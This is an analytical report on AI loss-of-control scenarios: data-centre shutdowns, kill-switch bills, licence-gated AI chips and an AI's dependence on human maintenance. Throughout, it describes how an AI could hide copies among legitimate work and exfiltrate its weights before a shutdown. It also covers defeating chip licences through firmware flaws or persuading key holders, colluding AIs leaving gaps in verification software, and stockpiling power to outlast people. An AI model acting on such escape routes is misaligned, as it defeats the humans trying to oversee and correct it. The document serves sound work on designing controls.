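A rough calculation shows how large the difference is. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. Producing a token of output takes about two operations per weight. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, all of which it uses for every token, and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

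Training: 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

One token of output: 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations

If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, finishing the training in 100 days takes about 35,000 chips. A running copy has no such deadline and mainly needs enough memory to hold the weights, which take up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each would just hold them, and 16 chips would leave room for the data the model is working on.

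| | Chips | Power, at 1.5 kilowatts per chip with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model in 100 days | 35,000 | 52 megawatts |
| Running one copy | 16 | 24 kilowatts |
| Running one copy compressed to four bits per weight | 4 | 6 kilowatts |

A utility knows about every customer that draws 52 megawatts, but it has no reason to notice an extra 24 kilowatts, about the average demand of 20 American homes, in an office building or a university. The machines that trained this model could also run more than 2,000 copies of it, so an AI that took over a small fraction of a large data centre could hide among legitimate work.

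Finding most of the copies may not be enough. If investigators have a 95% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, the chance of finding all 20 copies is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. With 100 copies, it is about 0.6%. Any copy they miss could make more as soon as it has access to other machines. Cutting the power also leaves a model's weights on the disks, so somebody who turns the machines back on without checking them could restart it.

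Colgan and colleagues therefore limit their analysis to an AI that can't quickly set itself up elsewhere. They add that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. They think cutting the power is unlikely to work if an AI can do that faster than people can detect it and issue an order. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* similarly distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, it recommends investing immediately in making society harder to attack.

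### What else makes a system hard to unplug

When officials at the British Foreign Office asked Oliver Sourbut, who works on AI risk, whether people could just unplug a dangerous AI, the answer was a list of properties that get in the way. Sourbut's *Can’t we just unplug it?* sets out six:

- Rapidity: the system gains power before anyone can react, as a flash flood does.
- Imperceptibility: people don't notice its growing power, or they notice the power but not the harm it is likely to do.
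- Robustness: it has no single point of failure, so stopping it means finding and disabling many parts.
- Dependence: people rely on it, so removing it damages other things they value, as the collapse of a large bank would.
- Defence: it can retaliate or protect itself, whether with weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal rights.
- Expansionism: it copies itself or grows, which also tends to produce the other five.

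A system doesn't need all six, since enough of any one could make it very hard to stop. Sourbut's "dependence" is people's dependence on the AI, the reverse of the dependence that is supposed to keep an AI under control. An AI may need people for electricity while people need its work, so both would lose something if people cut the power.

Developers already have commercial reasons to make their systems robust and to encourage dependence on them. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious design flaw, and Sourbut notes that they explicitly plan for someone pulling the power supply on some of their machines. The backup generators in Virginia protect against power loss on a larger scale. An AI would have more reason than its developers to develop imperceptibility, defence and expansionism, and Sourbut expected those properties to arrive later, if at all.

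Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble first, and thought that emotional attachment to AI companions might matter as much as economic reliance. This seems plausible for a public chatbot. In the Brown scenario, though, hardly anyone would miss the AI, and the resistance to cutting the power would come from other customers in the building.

### Who may give the order

Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies involved won't act, the realistic way to force a shutdown is for a judge to order the building's operator to turn the machines off. According to Heatmap's summary of their argument, this process might take long enough for the AI to copy itself somewhere else.

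The US government has emergency powers over electricity and has used them on data centres. Fortune (2026) reports that when a winter storm threatened the grid, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorised PJM, the utility Duke Energy and the Texas grid operator to tell data centres to start their backup generators. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) describes a similar order in October that allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to backup power if necessary. So officials can move a data centre off the grid at short notice when electricity is scarce. But these orders assume that the site will keep running on backup power, and they respond to electricity shortages rather than to threats such as an AI hacking hospitals.

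U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the summer of 2026. According to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the bill would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their products. It was still in committee in mid-September. An article on the website of Lieu's office argues for a kill switch by calling that year's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic "warning shots".

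Feldgoise and colleagues also list a Senate bill, S. 5417, a House bill from Tom Kean, and an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Some of the proposals would let government officials order a shutdown themselves. The California order took effect without a vote, but the federal bills will lapse and have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

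A duty on developers would have helped in July 2026, when the models were running on OpenAI's own computers. It would help less in the Brown scenario, where the developer has licensed the model to another firm and has no access to the machines. To work there, the law would have to cover the firm that modified the model, or prevent developers from licensing models on terms that give up control.

Colgan and colleagues mainly criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that it is still unclear even who would use shutdown switches, what the switches would turn off, and when that would be justified. A statute can easily name an official, but somebody then has to find out which company controls the generators at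 each site, keep a telephone number that works at any hour, and settle in advance what evidence is enough to justify a shutdown.

### The case for a tested shutdown

The authority to shut down an AI could still be useful. Today's most capable models run mostly in large data centres, which are expensive, can't be moved, and are easy to see from the road. In northern Virginia, dozens stand within a few miles of one another. A government could list the important sites, install switches that also disconnect the backup power, and practise using them. This should work against an AI that can't yet copy itself elsewhere.

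The incidents of 2026 support this argument. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that shutting down AI worldwide would be almost impossible, but that local measures could be enough for the incidents so far. He called a local switch "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. OpenAI's agents reached other companies' servers, but the models controlling them never left OpenAI's machines.

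A shutdown could be worthwhile even if a few copies survived. Suppose an AI is running 2,000 copies in one large data centre and has hidden five elsewhere. Cutting the data centre's power would remove 99.75% of its working capacity. The five remaining copies could try to rent or steal more machines, but defenders would face a much slower opponent and would know it existed.

Speed is the main difficulty. For a shutdown to stop every copy, people have to finish it before the AI has set itself up somewhere else:

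time to detect + time to decide + time to carry it out < time to copy and restart

A two-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and a copy compressed to four bits per weight takes about seven minutes. In September 2026, OpenAI needed about two and a half hours after an alert to stop a training run on its own computers. That is long enough to send five full copies of the two-terabyte model, although the AI would also need somewhere to run them. If a court order to cut the electricity took a day, and diesel generators then kept the computers running for another day, the AI would have time to send more than a hundred.

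If the data centre limits outgoing data as strictly as some of the air-gap plans would, copying the weights could take years, and even a slow legal process would still be fast enough. The risk of copying is also a reason to cut a site's network connection before its power. If officials cut the grid supply first, the AI may be able to keep sending data for hours on backup power.

Companies could save time by automating the decision to cut power. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that they are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources the agents need. Automatic systems can fail, as OpenAI's did in September. They can also shut down a site when nothing is wrong, and attackers might trigger a shutdown.

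The damage from a mistaken shutdown depends on what the site does. It might run hospital records or payments for thousands of organisations that have never used the AI. Disconnecting many sites at once could also disturb the grid. According to NS Energy, NERC explained that suddenly losing so much demand raises both voltage and frequency, and that planners have traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station instead. After the July 2026 event, PJM took nine minutes to bring the balance of supply and demand back within its limits, and the standards allow 30. That suggests the grid could cope with a planned shutdown of similar size, especially if operators did it in stages, but it is weak evidence about a much larger one.

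Even where the engineering is easy, the person with the switch may not want to use it. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned", because shutting down has competitive and operational costs. Suppose shutting down a site would cost its owner $50 million but prevent $5 billion of damage if the incident is real. Shutting down is worthwhile for society if the chance of a real incident is above 1%, since 1% of $5 billion is $50 million. If the owner would bear only $200 million of the damage, it gains from shutting down only when the chance is above 25%. Between 1% and 25%, the owner has a reason to wait for more evidence, even though everyone else would be better off if it acted.

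A law could narrow that gap by making the owner liable for more of the damage, or by compensating the owner for shutdowns that turn out to be unnecessary. Compensation would also make rehearsals easier to arrange. An operator that has never deliberately switched off a site doesn't know whether the generators will restart by themselves, which customers will lose data, or how long the site will take to recover. It could find out by shutting down one building at a time, on dates agreed with its customers and the utility.

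## Chips that stop unless people renew their licence

Under a scheme called offline licensing, an AI chip runs only while it has an unexpired digital licence, and somebody has to issue each new one. Diesel generators can keep a data centre running through a power cut, but they would not help if the chips' licences expired. Most of the scheme's designers had smugglers and reckless developers in mind, but it would also restrict an AI that had copied itself to machines nobody knew about, as long as those machines used chips that needed a licence.

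An order to stop is less reliable than an expiring licence, because whoever controls the machines can block the order. A chip cut off from all messages still stops when its licence expires. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that an expiring licence is the only dependable remote off switch. Guillotine's heartbeat works the same way over much shorter intervals.

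### From a signature to a stop

Two reports proposed such licences for AI chips in January 2024. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote one at RAND. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the other, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. A few months later, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out the simplest version step by step:

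1. A regulator creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys. The private key signs licences and stays secret. Every chip stores the public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one.
2. The regulator signs a licence, a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a fixed amount of use.
3. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature, its own name and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any licence it has used before. It then records the number permanently, so nobody can use the licence twice.
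4. A meter counts down as the chip works.
5. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. Until it finds one, it refuses to compute anything.

Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. His sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> of them, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in about 6.8 days. An owner could make the licence last twice as long by halving the clock speed, but the chip would do no more work in total. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other things a chip could meter, such as energy or the amount of data it moves to memory. A chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping.

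The scheme is "offline" because the chip needs no network connection. Its owner can email a list of chip numbers to the regulator and carry the licences in on a disk, so the method works with an air gap.

### How long a licence should last

Suppose every chip gets a 30-day licence, renewal dates are spread evenly over the month, and nobody has a spare licence. If the regulator stops renewing, the average chip runs for 15 more days and the last one stops after 30.

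If the aim is to stop an AI, the chips whose licences expire last matter most. Training the trillion-weight model in the earlier example took 35,000 chips, but running one copy took only 16. With one day to go, about 1,170 of the 35,000 chips would still have valid licences, enough to run more than 70 copies. An AI that could keep moving to the chips with the latest expiry dates would lose most of its computing power during the month, but could keep a copy running almost to the end.

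A shorter licence lets people stop the chips sooner but makes a failure of the licensing system more damaging. If licences last *L* days and the system fails for *d* days, where *d* is no more than *L*, the share of chips that stop is *d*/*L* and the average chip loses *d*²/(2*L*) days of running time. The table shows the effect of a three-day failure.

| Licence length | Average chip stops after a refusal | Last chip stops after a refusal | Chips stopped by a three-day failure | Average running time lost in that failure |
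|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 3% | 1.2 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 10% | 3.6 hours |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 43% | 15 hours |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 100% | 60 hours |

The real losses could be worse, because a training run that links thousands of chips may halt when a few of them drop out.

If owners renewed each 30-day licence when it had ten days left, a failure of less than ten days would not stop any chips. After a refusal, though, the average chip would run for 20 days instead of 15. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), a later paper on a hardware version, suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

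Hoarding licences is a bigger threat to these timings. An owner who had stored three unused 30-day licences for each chip could keep the last chip running for 120 days. Petrie replies that regulators could refuse to issue new licences until the chips provide signed evidence that they have used their old ones.

### Locks in firmware and locks in silicon

Petrie's 2024 design needs only new firmware. NVIDIA's description of its H100 chip implied that the chip already had the most important security features, including a check that rejects altered or outdated firmware. Petrie guessed that a robust version of the design would take about six months to develop and that chip owners could be using it within a year. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions in some of its processors, and CNAS (2024) mentions a November 2023 demonstration in which an Intel processor's security module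 restricted the use of an AI model.

These products did not have to withstand a determined owner with a laboratory. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden the technology, mainly against physical tampering.

The 2025 design, which aims to be much stronger, scatters thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential job, such as routing data, and works only while it has its own allowance, which resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

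Every block also generates a random number that its next licence must contain, which prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. This is harder to manage behind an air gap, because the chips have to send these numbers out. Petrie estimates that the numbers come to about 10 kilobytes. If that figure is for one chip, 10,000 chips would send out 100 megabytes at each renewal, which would take about 28 hours over a link limited to one kilobyte per second. An inspector also couldn't tell genuine random numbers from an encrypted message.

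Petrie and colleagues propose a different design that seals the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which monitors all data going in and out. If anyone tries to open it, the enclosure erases the chip's secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. The second processor could enforce more detailed rules than a simple stop, such as requiring a licence only for very large training runs.

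### What Congress was considering in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, was the closest the United States had come to a legal requirement, but it concerns where chips are rather than whether they may keep running. It would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Occasional audits at the buyer's site could satisfy it, but Rehman objects that owners could move chips before an audit they knew was coming.

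The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said representatives of NVIDIA, a member of the association, had told him privately the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). NVIDIA did not confirm this.

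In November the bill was one of three that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills. The Chip Security Act may be among them, but none of the three was law yet.

A tracking law could still make licensing easier to introduce later. To prove its location remotely, a chip needs a secret identity key that its owner can't copy to another chip, and protecting that key takes some of the same security hardware as enforcing a licence.

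### Chips without a lock

Licensing can't stop chips that don't check for a licence. The 2025 paper on security blocks cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had a lock from today, unlocked chips would still provide about 19% of the total after two years and 8% after three. An AI would need only a tiny fraction of that unlocked computing power to run a copy of itself.

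The designers propose a firmware update for chips already sold. Governments could compel owners to install it, or make it a condition of the warranty or of buying more chips. This should work for large companies that want to stay on good terms with their supplier, but not for smugglers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the US think tank CSIS, reports an estimate that more than a million downgraded NVIDIA chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022.

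Other manufacturers could also sell chips without locks. Chris Rohlf (2024), a security specialist who reviewed the RAND and CNAS proposals, argued that the proposed mechanisms offer no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has them. His claim is too strong if the purpose is to contain an AI, because an AI confined to chips without locks would still have fewer chips to expand onto. Petrie and colleagues accept that their scheme could govern only the AI that needs the most computing power, and that any state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the scheme.

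### Breaking the lock

Rohlf's warning about tampering is harder to answer. If all the chips share one software flaw, an attacker who finds it can unlock every chip with little extra effort. Rohlf wanted designs that force the attacker to repeat the difficult work for each chip.

The security blocks are meant to achieve this. If an attacker had a 99.9% chance of disabling any one block without damaging the chip, the chance of getting past all of them would be 37% with 1,000 independent blocks and about one in 22,000 with 10,000. The calculation fails if all the blocks share a flaw, so Petrie suggests mixing several types on each chip, including some that use no cryptography.

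Unlike a smuggler, an AI couldn't physically edit a circuit, but it might find a flaw in firmware, which is a type of software. OpenAI's models found and used an unknown software flaw in July 2026. The firmware version, which people could install soonest, is therefore the one that a capable AI is most likely to defeat by itself. It would probably need human help to defeat the hardware versions.

Some researchers want to rule out flaws by mathematical proof. Tegmark and Omohundro call this "the only path to controllable AGI" in the full title of their 2023 paper, *Provably safe systems*. O'Gara and colleagues want proofs for the most critical software, but think proving every component secure in every relevant situation would probably be unfeasible. Proving the firmware secure would also not stop someone from altering the circuit it runs on.

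### Who holds the signing keys

Anyone who steals the regulator's private key can issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroys every copy can permanently disable all the chips that depend on it. Petrie's main protection is to require several independent organisations to sign. If there are *n* keys and any *k* of them can produce a licence, then

keys a thief must steal = *k*

keys a saboteur must destroy = *n* − *k* + 1

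With five keys and a threshold of three, a thief must steal three keys and a saboteur must destroy three. Raising the threshold to four makes theft harder, but a saboteur then only has to destroy two. Backups protect against destruction, but each one gives thieves another target.

In the hardware design, a stolen key would be difficult to replace because the matching public key is part of the chip's circuitry. Petrie therefore recommends using different keys for different batches. If a million chips were divided into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock only 50,000 of them. In the 2024 design, the manufacturer's key for signing firmware needs just as much protection, since a thief could use it to approve firmware that ignores licences.

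Even with perfect security, the licensing body would have great power over anyone who uses AI chips. In August 2025 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) asked whether American chip controls were legitimate security policy or "the overextension of state power". Petrie and colleagues acknowledge significant potential for abuse. They suggest that several major states should have to approve any rules, and that chips should have a "bill of rights", a set of computations that no authority can forbid. CNAS says that licensing does not require secret monitoring or back doors.

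However, the bill of rights could weaken containment. Petrie and colleagues suggest always allowing clusters of chips too small to do anything highly dangerous. A cluster of 16 chips could run the trillion-weight model, even though it sounds small enough to qualify. They also warn that nobody could reliably correct a mistake in these permanent permissions later.

### An AI that influences the signers

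Petrie's list of attacks on the licensing system covers stolen keys, deleted keys and network failures, but not an AI that influences the people who hold the keys. This may be the most important gap for containment, because the AI would only need those people to keep renewing the licence as usual, whereas in the AI-box games it has to talk someone into releasing it.

A computer would have to approve nearly all renewals, because a million chips on 30-day licences would need about 33,000 a day. People would then have to notice a problem and intervene, which an AI could prevent by hiding the problem. Officials could decide each renewal themselves if the regulator licensed whole sites instead of single chips. With 500 sites, they would have about 17 cases a day, but after a year of uneventful renewals they might approve them with as little thought as many Claude Code users gave to approving commands.

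The licence also doesn't reveal what a chip is doing. In the Brown University scenario, the dangerous AI ran on machines that a firm had rented legitimately, and those machines would have had valid licences. The regulator would need to know which chips to cut off, or else refuse to renew any licences. Petrie hopes that later versions could license particular models or tasks.

Requiring several signatures is the closest thing the designers offer to a defence against persuasion. Suppose five governments hold keys and an AI has an independent 10% chance of persuading each. If any one of them can renew a licence, the AI has a 41% chance of getting it. If three must sign, the chance is about 0.9%, and if all five must sign, it is one in 100,000. But requiring all five signatures would also let any one government switch off everyone's chips. The signers also may not judge independently, as with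 Guillotine's administrators.

The AI could also influence the system before anyone signs a licence. Petrie and colleagues imagine having the latest AIs write the software that verifies what chips are doing, and using at least as much computing power for other AIs to check that software. If all these AIs shared a hidden aim, the ones writing the software could leave a gap and the ones checking it could ignore it.

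### Microbes that need a synthetic nutrient

Biologists have been building dependence into living things for decades. In 1977, Roy Curtiss and colleagues made a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that could not grow without certain nutrients, as the review *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* recounts. The weakness of this method is that microbes outside the laboratory can find the missing nutrients in their surroundings or get them from other microbes, as *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* explains. An AI might similarly find unlocked chips.

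In 2015 several groups addressed this by making bacteria depend on synthetic substances. One common method changes an essential gene so that the cell needs an artificial amino acid to make a working protein from it. Natural environments do not supply this amino acid, a building block of proteins. Mutations can still free a microbe from its dependence, and the US National Institutes of Health sets a limit of one escape per 100 million cells.

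| Microbe | Measured escape rate | Escapes at that rate per billion |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* that needs an artificial amino acid | 1.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per cell division | 14,000 |
| 18 strains that need the drug theophylline | 1.8 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 2.9 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per cell | 1,800 to 29,000 |
| *Bacillus subtilis* that needs an artificial amino acid | Below 3.67 × 10<sup>−10</sup> per cell over 15 days | Fewer than 0.4 |
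| NIH limit | 10<sup>−8</sup> per cell | 10 |

The first result, from the 2015 study *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid*, is more than a thousand times the NIH limit. The theophylline figures, from *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes*, may be too high, because most were at the lowest level the test could detect. *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis* describes the *Bacillus* strains, which were comfortably within the limit. All these designs made microbes depend on an added chemical, but their results differed by a factor of tens of thousands, and only measurement could show which designs were good enough.

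If two independent safeguards each fail in one in 100,000 cells, both will fail in about one in ten billion. *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* describes a yeast built on this principle. The same reasoning is behind mixing several types of security block on a chip.

Biologists can measure such low rates because they can easily test huge numbers of cells. If none of about 300 million cells escapes, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below the NIH limit, and a millilitre of dense culture contains more cells than that. The cells are nearly identical and mutate independently. Any that escape grow into colonies that researchers can count, and the colonies stay in the dish. But a test on a plate doesn't reproduce everything a microbe would meet in a river or a gut.

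Safeguards on an AI can't be tested in a comparable way. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a million trials may provide little more evidence than one. An AI can also study the safeguard, whereas mutations occur regardless of how the safeguard works. And a trial in which the AI escaped could do serious harm.

Engineers could test the chips themselves, as they could the microbes. They could let the licences on 3,000 chips expire under varied conditions, and if every chip stopped, they could be fairly sure that fewer than one in a thousand would fail to stop in normal use. They could also pay specialists to attack the locks and to dismantle a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorised changes. They have no similar way to measure how often officials would keep signing renewals for an AI that had given them good reasons to.

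## Whether needing human maintenance keeps an AI under control

Licensed chips make an AI depend on people by design, but AI systems already depend on people to run power stations, replace broken parts and make new chips. An AI would lose all of this if it killed everyone, so it has a reason to keep people alive, though it is less clear that it has a reason to do what they want.

### Why killing everyone might be suicide

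Jeffrey Heninger made the argument in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post for the research group AI Impacts. TAI, or transformative AI, means AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Heninger was replying to Yudkowsky, who had written in 2022 that losing to a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. Heninger thought both sides would lose. His reasoning has five steps:

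1. AI runs on electricity from a grid that people operate, and on hardware that wears out. He gives a GPU a life of about five to seven years.
2. Replacing GPUs takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step has only a few key companies, in different parts of the world, and much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads and not in any document.
3. If everyone died, the grid and the supply chain would stop.
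4. An AI that wants to take over has long-term goals, and it must keep running to pursue them.
5. It can't be confident that it could do all this work itself until it has tried.

An AI that killed everyone before trying would be gambling its future on untested skills.

Heninger accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do the jobs without people, but replies that it would still need to test whether it could do them. Robots with hands as good as a person's would help a great deal but would not be enough, since most people have such hands and still find skilled trades hard to learn. The AI could run the tests before it attacked anyone, but Heninger expects people to notice. He thinks it is much easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid than to see that it is lying about its goals.

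The AI might also enslave or persuade people with the skills to maintain its hardware. Heninger replies that it would need all the relevant people, who live in many countries, and that this is much harder than winning over a small, chosen group. But the AI wouldn't have to recruit each of them, because a technician in a chip factory already maintains the machines for a wage and doesn't need to know or care which AI will run on the chips.

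Finally, the AI might not mind dooming itself. Heninger answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power, but he admits that some people commit murder-suicide and that an AI might do something similar. Dependence also can't deter an AI that doesn't think far enough ahead. A commenter on the post described a fairly weak AI that plays the villain, seizes a large share of the world's computers and power supply, and does terrible damage. Later it needs maintenance, and nobody is left to do it.

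Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, criticised the post in the comments on AI Impacts. He agreed that an AI would need people for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how many days. He complained that Heninger had never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and had therefore missed obvious partial solutions. Byrnes suggested imagining a person with the influence AIs may soon have, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI run without people.

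The finance chief could buy solar panels, batteries and spare machines, for example. One copy of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example draws 24 kilowatts. Solar panels in a sunny place produce about a fifth of their rated power on average, so 120 kilowatts of panels and a large set of batteries could keep it running. The panels would fit on a supermarket roof. This equipment would let the AI run for longer without human help, though it still couldn't make a chip or replace a cable.

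### How long the chips would last

If a share *f* of the chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *f*)<sup>*t*</sup>. One common estimate of *f* comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* gives 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory in 54 days:

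(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9% a year

At that rate, half the chips would be left after about seven years. TrendForce reports the same annual figure and a loss of 27% over three years, which adds the yearly losses together, but the formula above gives 25%.

However, not every interruption means a chip has died. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting training after faults, cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a smaller study in which it could fix 73%. Meta's interruption rate has also fallen. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions a day per thousand servers. GPUs and their memory caused 32% of these. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about three such interruptions a year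 for every 100 GPUs.

The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran in Tennessee from 2012 to 2019. According to *SSH-Net* (2026), 4,220 of the 19,319 GPUs in the cleaned data had at least one serious failure. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* puts their total running time at more than 100,000 years, so about 4% failed per year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a much higher failure rate from the same machine, with an average life of 2.8 years, or 0.3 failures a year. That is hard to reconcile with the data, because about four-fifths of the GPUs would have failed at that rate. The 2.8 years may be the average life of only the GPUs that failed.

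Hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed far more often, at 2–5% a month according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), and the manufacturer often had to repair it. These rates may cover more than GPUs.

| Where the rate comes from | Failures per year | Half are left after | Share left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's later job | 3% | 23 years | 74% |
| Titan | 4% | 17 years | 66% |
| Llama 3 | 9% | 7 years | 39% |
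| IBM, at 2% a month | 22% | 3 years | 9% |
| IBM, at 5% a month | 46% | 1 year | 0.2% |

All these machines had staff looking after them, so an abandoned data centre would probably do worse. Titan's GPUs lasted longer where cooling was better, and its staff rebuilt parts of the machine three times. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois and found many faults that clear only after a reset or reboot. One memory fault continued for 17 days because no monitoring alerted anyone to reset the GPU. An AI in charge of the cluster's software could do most of the resets itself, but not physical work such as unclogging a cooling pipe.

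On the other hand, an AI could keep running after losing nearly all its chips. The data centre that trained the trillion-weight model had 35,000 chips, and one copy needs only 16 to run. Even at IBM's higher rate, it would take more than 12 years for failures to reduce 35,000 chips to 16. Chip failures would slow the AI and stop its growth long before they shut it down.

### How long the electricity would last

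Electricity would fail much sooner. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una, an engineer who had spent many months in power-station control rooms, made a rough estimate for a newspaper column's website in answer to a reader's question. Una considered what would happen if the staff vanished within hours, and if they had enough warning to prepare and some of them stayed.

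| Type of power station | If staff vanish suddenly | If some staff prepare and stay |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many shut down within 12–18 hours | Fuel for 45–60 days, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Natural gas | Pipelines lose pressure in 1–3 days | Little or no fuel stored on site |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Perhaps a year or more before refuelling |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

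The whole grid would fail before most of these stations did, because sudden failures in one place unbalance the rest. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power stations went down within a few hours, even though their staff were at work. Operators in western New York acted quickly and kept an isolated part of the grid running, with nearly 6,000 megawatts. Nuclear stations are also vulnerable because they rely on grid power to cool their fuel after a shutdown and have only backup supplies on site, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency.

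These estimates are informal and old, dating from when coal produced about half of US electricity. They also assume that nobody is at the controls. An AI could do some of an operator's work through software, such as adjusting a station's output or disconnecting part of the grid, but it could not push coal onto a conveyor.

Heninger is probably right about a sudden catastrophe. An AI that had made no preparations would lose the grid in about a day and its backup generators when the diesel ran out. But Byrnes is right that preparation matters a great deal. With some solar panels or a hydroelectric dam, and a few hundred cooperative people, an AI might last for years.

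### When AI might stop needing people

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to define the point at which dependence ends. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. The AIs would have to mine quartz, make chips, build power stations and repair the robots that did all this. Being able to do this work is not enough, because if people still did the physical work at power stations when they died, even very capable AIs might not build robots fast enough to keep the power running.

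Cotra thinks self-sufficiency might come within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. In their debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, most of the difference came from three questions.

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether robots lack good bodies or good brains. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks the human hand is far better than any robot hand on sale, and that durability matters just as much. A person can work for decades, while a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is useless to most businesses.

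Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suggested that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on that knowledge because doing so is profitable, and expects future AIs to learn the rest quickly by trial and error.

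The third question is whether automation will stop just short of replacing every worker. Lee expects businesses to automate 95–99% of a job with specialised machines and pay a person to do the rest. For example, someone would still have to be at a mine in Chile when a robot got stuck. If Lee is right, a few people could remain essential for a long time.

Production of humanoid robots is growing fast from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 of them in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* (2026) reports that more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, and that theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the latest growth. Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026)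 reports that industrial use is growing too. But Sellers's *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026) notes that most humanoids were still in labs and showrooms in October.

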